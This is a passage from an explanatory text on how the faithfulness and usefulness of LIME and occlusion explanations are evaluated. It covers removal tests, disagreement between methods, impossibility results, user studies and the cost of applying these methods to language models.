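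Tests like these can only cover reasons that researchers think to plant. A network that combines dozens of weak clues may be harder to explain than one that relies on a made-up token.

### Removal tests

An ordinary neural network doesn't come with a list of the words it used. Removal tests instead assume that the model's score should change a lot when an important word is removed. Zhou and Shah give formulas for several of these tests. Below, *f*(*x*) is the model's score for a text *x* of *L* words, and the explanation ranks the words from most to least important.

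- *Comprehensiveness* removes the words in order of rank and averages the fall in the model score: Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top *l* words)] / (*L* + 1), for *l* from 0 to *L*. Higher is better.
- *Sufficiency* starts from an empty text, adds the words in order of rank and averages the remaining gap: Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(only the top *l* words)] / (*L* + 1). Lower is better.
- *Decision flip on the top word* is the share of texts whose predicted class changes when the top word goes. Higher is better.
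- *Fraction removed before a flip* is the share of words that have to go, in order of rank, before the predicted class changes. Lower is better, and it equals 1 if the class never changes.
- *Deletion rank correlation* compares the explanation's scores with the falls in the model score when each word is removed on its own. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.
- *Area under the deletion curve* plots the model score against the share of words removed in order of rank. Lower is better.

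Comprehensiveness is the model's original score minus the average height of the deletion curve, so comprehensiveness and the deletion test nearly always agree. Some papers compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a fixed number of top words instead of averaging over all possible numbers of top words, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) does in its definitions. The two measures are easy to mix up. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives the standard formulas but swaps their descriptions.

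For example, the OR model from earlier scores the three-word review "Warm, witty, brief." as 0.2 + 0.6·(warm OR witty) + 0.1·brief. With equal weights, LIME gives the words 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, while occlusion gives them 0, 0 and 0.1.

In LIME's order, "warm" is removed first, then "witty", then "brief". The model score is 0.9 before any removal, then 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The falls from the starting score are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.7, so comprehensiveness is 1.3/4 = 0.325. In occlusion's order, "brief" is removed first and the model score runs 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, so comprehensiveness is 0.9/4 = 0.225.

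The sufficiency test starts from the empty text and adds words in each method's order. LIME's order adds "warm" first, and the model's scores are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps from the full-text score of 0.9 are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.225. Occlusion's order adds "brief" first, and the gaps are 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 0, an average of 0.325.

| Test | LIME | Occlusion | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
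| Comprehensiveness | 0.325 | 0.225 | LIME |
| Sufficiency | 0.225 | 0.325 | LIME |
| Decision flip on the top word (threshold 0.5) | no | no | neither |
| Fraction removed before a flip | 2/3 | 1 | LIME |
| Deletion rank correlation | −1 | 1 | occlusion |
| Average height of the deletion curve | 0.575 | 0.675 | LIME |

LIME does better on four of the tests but gets the worst possible result on another, even though the explanation and the model are the same. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such metrics on tabular data because there are so many that users don't know which to rely on.

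### Searching for the best result

Occlusion gets a perfect rank correlation by definition, because it scores each word by how much the model score falls when that word alone is removed, and the test ranks words by the same falls. Zhou and Shah prove that no explanation can beat occlusion on this test or on whether removing the top-ranked word flips the decision. With two classes, if there is at least one word whose removal would flip the decision, removing the word with the largest fall will flip it.

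They then ask why anyone should use LIME if a removal test defines a good explanation, since a program could search for the ranking that scores best on that test. Their program builds each ranking one word at a time, starting with the most important, and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They tried it on a classifier of film reviews averaging 19 words.

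| Test | LIME | Occlusion | Search | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.740 | 0.218 |
| Sufficiency | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.212 |
| Decision flip on the top word | 25.5% | 26.4% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Fraction removed before a flip | 28.1% | 40.6% | 25.2% | 72.3% |
| Deletion rank correlation | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.438 | 0.004 |

The search beat LIME on the combined measure by 0.720 to 0.649 and was slightly faster, at 4.4 seconds per explanation against 4.8. Occlusion flipped the decision in 26.4% of the reviews, and no single deletion could flip it in the rest. LIME came within one percentage point of that maximum, so this test is nearly useless for telling LIME and occlusion apart.

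Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search's explanations exploited the quirks of the test they were designed for and were useless otherwise. The search's explanations needed the fewest removals to flip a decision, although the search wasn't designed to minimize this number, and they identified planted words about as well as LIME's did. Zhou and Shah therefore recommend the search over LIME. However, it only ranks words, so users can't tell whether the first word matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

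The search also shows how to interpret results on removal tests. LIME's comprehensiveness of 0.682 means that the model's score falls quickly when LIME's top words are removed. It doesn't establish that LIME is more faithful than occlusion, because the test, like LIME but unlike occlusion, removes many words together. A test that measured how far explanations are from one method's scores would always favour that method. Tests with planted words provide stronger evidence because the explanation method has no access to the right answer.

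### Recent tests on language models

A high comprehensiveness score can also mean only that the model performs badly when any words are missing. Comparing the explanation with random words helps to rule this out. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the original prediction survives, then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. The explanation's *win rate* is the share of random sets it beats, so chance would give 50%.

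Basu and Chakraborty calculated win rates for seven language models with up to eight billion parameters on four English datasets. They removed the other tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts. The choice of method sometimes reversed the result. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence followed from another, explanations based on attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. In five of 28 such comparisons, switching methods moved the win rate across the 55% threshold they require for positive evidence. Deletion tended to give higher rates on short texts, and replacement on long film reviews.

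With deletion, explanations did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 cases, but about a third of these were within three points of 50%, so they aren't clearly worse than chance. The worst explanations mostly came from gradients that gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty tested only attention and gradients, so we can't tell from their results how LIME or occlusion would do. But their point about removal rules applies to any explanation, and agreement between two rules is better evidence than a high score on one.

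They also compared win rates with ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency on written reasoning by ten recent models. On comprehensiveness, the two approaches disagreed in 44% of cases. In nearly all of these, the reasoning scored well on ordinary comprehensiveness but not on win rate, because removing random tokens did about as much damage.

Other recent work still relies mainly on deletion curves. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method, which links attributions into a graph, won all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. These comparisons used two sets of questions with Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and they don't establish how good the underlying attributions are. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does test LIME and occlusion on six language models, but with only seven prompts.

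### Retraining after the removal

Removing words can produce text unlike the model's training data, so a fall in the model's score may partly reflect how strange the text is. The *remove and retrain* test (ROAR) avoids this by training a new model on texts with the top-ranked words removed. The further accuracy falls below what it would be after removing random words, the better the explanations. Pham and colleagues used this test to compare deletion with input marginalisation.

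But the new model may not use the same words as the old one. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "recommended", and the original model uses only "superb". A perfect explanation would pick "superb", but the new model could learn from "recommended" and be just as accurate, so the test would rate the perfect explanation as worthless. The test measures how much information the chosen words add to the rest of the text, which is related to what the original model used but not the same.

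Retraining is also expensive, and often impossible for closed models. Huang and colleagues left such tests out of their study of ChatGPT because of the cost and limited access. F-Fidelity needs less training because it fine-tunes the existing model to handle missing words before running a removal test. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests how the model would behave if it could handle damaged texts, while an auditor needs to know how the model in use behaves.

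In their work on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and if training has prepared the model for such changes. By this definition, LIME can't be faithful to a classifier that has never seen texts with missing words, even if LIME's scores predict the effect of every deletion. The training requirement seems too strict for someone who only wants to know how the classifier reacts to deletions, and more sensible for someone who wants to know what it learned.

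### When explanations disagree

A user who can't run any of these tests may compare several methods and hope they agree. In Bastings and colleagues' example of a film review, one gradient method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, while LIME gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

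Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had run into disagreements between explanation methods. Almost all of them thought the scores were not comparable between methods. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead, so Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these. For example, one explanation of a loan decision might list income (+), debts (−) and age (+), in that order, while another lists income (+), age (−) and debts (−). Both contain the same three features, but they disagree on the order of debts and age and on the sign of age.

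| Measure | What it is | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top *k* features on both lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | share on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share on both lists in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same sign and position | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |
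| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. For an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Both scored the same image regions, which left them fewer ways to differ than the separate words of an article. The gradient methods scored single pixels and disagreed strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.001 between two of them.

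Agreement should also be compared with chance. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared explanations by their top five features, out of only seven. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average, so high feature agreement means little there.

Disagreement between two explanations doesn't prove that either is wrong. LIME and occlusion rank the words of "Warm, witty, brief." in opposite orders, although both compute their scores correctly. LIME averages over many partial texts, while occlusion removes single words. A user who finds such a conflict should first check whether the methods measure the same thing.

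Practitioners seem to choose between explanations on other grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half of them academics. The participants often favoured the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, or the explanation that matched their intuition. An explanation that matches intuition is plausible, but it may not be faithful to the model. Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with words that people had highlighted and found no detectable correlation between faithfulness and plausibility.

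Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc rules or were unsure, therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the explanations match the model, because the training would have rewarded it.

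### What no reading of the scores can reveal

Some attribution methods cannot answer certain questions about a model, even when the user computes the scores exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on some baseline data. It is *linear* in the paper's sense if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates have both properties.

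Suppose a model approves loans on income alone. Its output is 0.7 for one applicant and 0.5 on average, so a complete method has to give income an attribution of 0.2, the whole difference. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. Two models can both produce these numbers even if the output rises with income around this applicant's level in one and falls in the other. Income's attribution is 0.2 in both, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

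The theorem generalises this example. For almost any two kinds of behaviour near an input, a flexible enough class of models contains one model of each kind with identical attributions. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, the worst-case chances of being right for each kind therefore add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. Neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also show that even for one family of very simple formulas, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

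LIME and occlusion don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their scores need not add up to any particular total. The theorem also concerns features that vary continuously, such as income. The proof would extend to features with many distinct values, but it doesn't cover features with only two, such as whether a word is present or absent.

A method can fall outside the theorem and still be unreliable. If occlusion replaces the applicant's income with the average, and a person with the average income gets 0.5, occlusion also assigns 0.2 to income in both models. LIME with quartiles compares the applicant's income band with the others, so it can't show what happens within the band either. LIME with closely spaced samples and no quartiles estimates the slope near the applicant and would usually get the direction right.

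Bilodeau and colleagues tested this version of LIME on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method's explanations to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a gradient method that is also complete and linear, were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME did much better than chance on some but not all of the tabular datasets. It was close to chance on images, but each feature was a single pixel, so this result is weak evidence about LIME with superpixels.

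*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which is that separate scores for each feature can't represent even some very simple functions when a group of features is correlated. The paper recommends scoring groups of features instead. The earlier OR and AND models show why this might help, since LIME gave *a* and *b* the same scores for OR as for AND when all masks counted equally.

These limits arise even when nobody is trying to deceive the user. A developer can also build a discriminatory model whose LIME explanations look harmless.

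If a model always gives the same output for the same input, an occlusion score is exactly the effect of removing or replacing part of that input in one particular way. A LIME score describes a part's average effect over many partial copies of the input, to the extent that the surrogate fits. Neither score shows how the model would respond to a different change, such as a small rise in income or another word in the same place.

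Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering those questions directly, by making the change and running the model. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. If a user varies one feature by up to 5% and wants to detect any change in the output above 1%, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting it, by their formula. For ten features that can vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, four times as many as LIME uses by default.

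## What people can do with the explanations

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help the person reading it. Researchers test whether LIME and occlusion help by asking people to make a decision about a model and checking whether the explanations improve that decision. The results depend heavily on which decision people are asked to make.

### Noticing that a model is bad

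Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf with no snow in the picture for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw LIME explanations for the same ten photographs and answered again.

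| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group took a second look without explanations. Some of the students might have noticed the snow anyway.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this problem by using different people for each condition. They trained a similar wolf and husky classifier. In each of three rounds, online participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without explanations. By the last round, people who had also studied occlusion maps were right 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen only the predictions. A third group saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier and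 did slightly worse than people with no maps, so the benefit came from what the occlusion maps showed. The study didn't include LIME, but it is better evidence than the original experiment that attributions can expose this kind of fault.

### Choosing between two models

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained two classifiers to sort messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The first learned from the original messages, and the second from a version without many of the words that wouldn't help classify other text. To test how well both would work in practice, they collected 819 web pages on each topic.

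| Training data | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by test accuracy would choose the worse classifier, which relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six messages and with at most six words each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a greedy method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. The messages were either random or selected by an algorithm called *submodular pick*. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers. Workers were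 good at finding the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and submodular pick. No group saw the messages without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

### A few explanations to stand for the whole model

Submodular pick is for someone who has time to read only a few explanations. It looks for a small set that covers as many of the model's important words as possible without repetition. Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the absolute value of word *j*'s coefficient in the explanation of text *i*. The importance of a word over all the texts is

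*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ),

and the coverage of a set *V* of explanations is

*c*(*V*) = Σ *I*ⱼ, over all words *j* that have a nonzero coefficient in at least one explanation in *V*.

Suppose there are four texts, every coefficient is 1 and the user will read two explanations. "Posting" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3 ≈ 1.73. "Host" and "church" each appear in two, so their importance is √2 ≈ 1.41. "Re" and "Bible" each appear in one, so their importance is 1.

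| Text | Words in the explanation | Coverage alone | Coverage added after text 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host, Re | 4.15 | – |
| 2 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 3 | Posting, church | 3.15 | 1.41 |
| 4 | Bible, church | 2.41 | 2.41 |

The algorithm picks text 1 first because it has the highest coverage. It then picks text 4, which has the lowest coverage alone but adds the most new words. Finding the best set would take too long for a large collection, so the algorithm picks one text at a time, always the one that adds the most coverage. Coverage is *submodular*, meaning that a text never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one within it. This guarantees that the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

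The method favours common words, so it can miss a rare fault. For example, a word with a coefficient of 0.5 in a single text has an importance of 0.71, while a word with a coefficient of 0.1 in 400 texts has an importance of 6.3. The method also counts a word as covered no matter how small its coefficient is in the chosen explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues had no version for images, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another.

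They also tested the method with simulated users. They added ten artificial words to product reviews and made each word twice as common in one class as in the other, but only in the training and validation data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost equal but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user distrusted every artificial word that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer doubtful predictions. LIME led to the better forest more often than the greedy method did, and submodular pick helped most when the user saw only a few explanations. A real user would also have to work out which words to distrust.

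### Repairing a model

Crowd workers also tried to improve the worse of the two message classifiers. Ten workers each saw ten explanations, with ten words in each, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the marked words. Five new workers then did the same for each of the new classifiers, and after one more round there were 250 classifiers.

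Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. Workers took an average of 3.6 minutes per round. With submodular pick, they removed about 200 words in each sequence of three rounds, compared with 157 when the messages were random, and accuracy rose more. This experiment is the most convincing of the 2016 experiments with people because it measures accuracy on new data instead of asking for an opinion. However, no group worked from a plain list of common words. Someone with such a list might also have crossed out "Posting", so LIME may account for only part of the improvement.

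### Predicting what the model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In one test, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's output for new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other test, they predicted how the network would respond to an edited version of an input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

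People's accuracy on the census data rose by 11.3 percentage points with LIME, from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points). Practice may explain some of this gain, because everyone worked without explanations first, but the same was true for the four other explanation methods, and their gains were at most 5.3 points. On film reviews, the gain with LIME was 1.0 point (95% confidence interval about −9 to 11). That interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit on text, but the study provides no good evidence of one.

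One of their failures would have misled even a careful reader. The network gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the label became negative. LIME's explanation included all three original words but gave them weights below 0.04, and its intercept was 0.91, so a reader would expect the label to stay positive. LIME had estimated the effect of removing "human", not of replacing it with "devoid".

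The students rated LIME's explanations higher than any other method's on both kinds of data, although LIME hardly helped them with film reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict correctly, which is a reason for caution about studies that only ask for opinions. In *Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues, 2025), non-experts rated explanations for practical qualities such as clarity on a scale from −3 to 3. LIME's charts scored −0.16, and explanations written by a language model scored 1.00. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which LIME did worse on understanding, trust and satisfaction than counterfactual explanations, which show a changed input that gets a different prediction. These results suggest that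 LIME's presentation could be better, but they don't show which explanations lead to better decisions.

Colin and colleagues repeated their prediction test on two harder tasks. For leaves from two plant families, people with occlusion maps did about 10% better than people without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, neither occlusion nor any of the five other methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. A map that highlights the background is enough to reveal that snow matters, but one that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour matters. In their data, explanations helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their suggestion, but the data cover only three tasks.

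They also compared these results with deletion curves and found that some of the methods that scored best on the deletion test were among the least useful to people. Removal tests therefore can't replace user studies.

### Deciding whether to accept a prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues used only simulated users to test whether explanations help people decide if they should trust a prediction. They labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those words were removed. The simulated user applied the same rule to LIME's surrogate. It identified trustworthy predictions better with LIME than with the other methods, but it knew exactly which words to distrust.

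Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), including Ribeiro, tested the decision with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Hase's co-author is a different Bansal, Mohit.) They noted that in most earlier studies the model was much more accurate than the people, so people would have done best by accepting every answer. They therefore chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which the classifier was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Each condition had about 100 people. One group saw the classifier's answer and its confidence, and others also saw the words LIME ranked as most important.

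On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the classifier's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. That difference could easily be chance, and the highlights brought no significant gain on the book reviews either. On beer reviews, the highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, highlights for the predicted class improved accuracy when the classifier was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot. In a third task, which used law school admission questions, explanations written by experts didn't improve overall accuracy either.

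In another condition, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand. These highlights weren't significantly better than LIME's, so LIME's odd word choices were probably not the main problem. Highlights that support the predicted answer give people a reason to accept it. People also need a sign that the answer might be wrong, and the confidence score already provides one.

A later study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), compared LIME with showing people similar examples, on census data and short biographies. When Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley ranked the results by people's accuracy in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), similar examples came first on both tasks, while LIME came below the control condition on census data and above it on biographies. Hase and Bansal had found LIME useful on the same kind of census data, but they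 asked students to predict the network's answer, and an explanation can help with that without helping people judge whether the answer is right.

Kenny and colleagues also asked whether language models could stand in for human participants, since user studies are expensive and hard to reproduce. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies. In a task about improving a classifier, the explanation rankings of 12 models correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of these correlations were clearly above zero. Kenny and colleagues recommend using tests with language models alongside human studies.

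Irrelevant information can also increase trust in a model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed its predictions to 83 people. Those who also saw accurate but unhelpful details, such as charts of the candidate's grades, agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. The study didn't test LIME or occlusion, and it deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have shown that the model relied on race and gender. Its result is still a reason to be cautious about explanations that look thorough, whatever method produced them.

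### Faults that nobody suspects

The successful experiments of 2016 had the important advantage of testing for faults that were already known and easy to recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues had put the snow in the training data themselves and knew about the problem with the message headers. Both faults could appear in an explanation as a patch or a word, and people needed only common sense to recognise them, since anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf.

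Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations help people who don't know which faults to look for. They tested four gradient methods, a method that measures a model's use of concepts the user names, and a method that finds influential training examples, but not LIME or occlusion. They asked 200 people, only some of whom knew which faults to look for, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Among those who didn't know, the median rating of a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only median of 2 came from people who knew about the possible faults and used the concept method.

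Part of the problem would affect LIME and occlusion too. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays, and the gradient methods could highlight the tag only in images that contained it. Similarly, LIME can't score snow in a photograph without snow. The gradient methods also failed to reveal reliance on a blurred background. As with the sepia photographs, the difficulty is that the blur isn't a separate part of the image.

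Adebayo and colleagues also found that gradient methods often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. Occlusion should do this less, because hiding something the network ignores shouldn't change its score, unless the network reacts to the covering patch. To check for a fault, they recommend explaining the score of the class linked to the suspected feature, using inputs that contain it. This makes sense for LIME too, but it only helps someone who already suspects a particular feature.

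### Reading a LIME chart

Many people can't read LIME's chart without help. Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, interviewed six people about charts for models that predict rain in Australia. Three of the six had some knowledge of machine learning, but only one could say why the model had made its prediction. All six had trouble with the bars, partly because the numbers didn't seem to add up. In one chart, afternoon humidity had a weight of 0.31 towards rain, although the model gave rain a probability of only 0.21.

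These numbers are consistent because a weight is not a share of the predicted probability. Other columns can lower the prediction, and the surrogate's total also includes an intercept that the bars don't show. After an explanation of the chart, the interviewees rated their ability to interpret it at 7.66 out of 10 on average, up from 3.66.

Suppose a chart gives "Posting" a large weight towards atheism, and the weight stays large with other seeds and kernel widths. The reader can conclude that the classifier's score for atheism tends to fall when the word is missing from this message. Since the word has nothing to do with atheism, this is a good reason to distrust the classifier, even if the prediction is correct.

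A chart full of sensible words is much weaker evidence in a model's favour. The model may rely on headers in other messages, or on something that no single word can express. The chart also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Before trusting the model, the reader should look at explanations for varied inputs and measure the model's accuracy on data from a different source. Testing the message classifier on web pages revealed its weakness without any explanation, but couldn't show that "Posting" was one of the causes.

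## Computing LIME and occlusion on a language model

A film-review classifier returns a probability, which occlusion and LIME can use directly as the model score. A language model returns text, which the user first has to turn into a number. The user also has to choose which parts of the prompt to remove and pay for every call, and the answer may differ from one call to the next.

### Turning an answer into a number

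There are four common choices of model score.

| Model score | What the provider must return | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence that the model states in its answer | text | round numbers hide small effects |
| The probability of a label such as "positive" | probabilities for the next token | other ways of starting the answer take probability away from the label |
| The log-probability of a fixed answer | the probability of every token in a text the user supplies | a change of wording counts as a change of answer |
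| The similarity between the old answer and the new one | text | the result depends on the measure of similarity |

The probability of a label works well as the score if the answer is always a single word. But a model might reply "positive" to the full review and "The review is positive" once a word is missing. The probability of "positive" as the first token then falls, although the classification is the same. Dividing this probability by the combined probability of "positive" and "negative" removes most of this effect. Some providers return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so a label that drops off the list has no score.

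For a longer answer, the user can keep the original text and measure how likely the model is to produce it from a shortened prompt. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, use the score

log *P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), over all tokens *t* of the answer,

where *x* is the prompt and *y* is the original answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the second to 0.1. The sum falls from −1.02 to −2.63, so the sentence scores 1.61.

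Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, divide this sum by the number of tokens. They point out that the user may need probabilities for the model's whole vocabulary, because removing part of the input can make an original token so unlikely that it is no longer among the few most likely.

If the provider returns only text, the user can generate a new answer from each shortened prompt and compare it with the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures of similarity. One compares the two texts as lists of numbers from an embedding model, and another, BERTScore, matches them token by token. A third uses a separate model to check whether one text implies the other. The choice matters because "The trial found a benefit" and "The trial found no benefit" share nearly all their words, so a measure of general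 similarity may give them a high score despite their opposite meanings.

In tests on summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that explanations based on log-probability did well whichever score they used for evaluation, so they recommend log-probability where it is available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore came closest to log-probability. They also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations better showed how the model had written a summary, and more chose BERTScore than log-probability. They infer that having access only to the model's text may sometimes be no disadvantage, but this goes too far because the participants could judge only how plausible the explanations looked.

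### Which parts to remove

A prompt usually contains instructions and a question as well as the document. If LIME deletes "positive or negative" from the instructions, the model may write a paragraph about the film instead of a label, and the instructions will get the highest scores. These scores are accurate but useless to someone who wants to know which words of the review mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore keep template strings such as "Context:" fixed and, in question answering, the question too. Someone who suspects that the question itself is misleading the model should instead split it into parts.

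Tokens are usually too small to be useful parts. A model may split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and removing the first token reverses the meaning. Words are easier to interpret, but long documents contain too many to test efficiently. Sentences and retrieved passages take fewer model calls to test, but removing one can change what another means. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

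### Counting the calls

The table compares a 20-word review with a 2,000-word document made up of 100 sentences in ten passages. Each occurrence of a word counts as a separate part. The last column uses ten masks per part, the rate that Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose for their version of LIME.

| Parts | Number of parts | Occlusion | LIME, package default | LIME, ten masks per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
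| Words of the review | 20 | 21 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Words of the document | 2,000 | 2,001 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Sentences of the document | 100 | 101 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Passages of the document | 10 | 11 | 5,000 | 100 |

LIME's default of 5,000 samples is wasteful for the ten passages, which have only 1,024 possible masks. For the 2,000 words, it provides only two and a half samples per coefficient. Calls on the document also cost more than calls on the review, because providers charge by length. With about half the words missing on average, 5,000 calls send the model about 50,000 words for the review and 5 million for the document.

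Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 GPT-4o predictions with 1,000 samples each would cost over $100. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, make fewer calls to the model by using its own explanation to guide the search.

The user can also start with sentences and split only the most important ones into words. If three 20-word sentences stand out, occlusion needs 101 calls for the sentences and 60 more for the words, instead of 2,001. However, if two sentences state the same fact, each may score close to zero, and the user won't split either into words.

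### Telling an effect from chance

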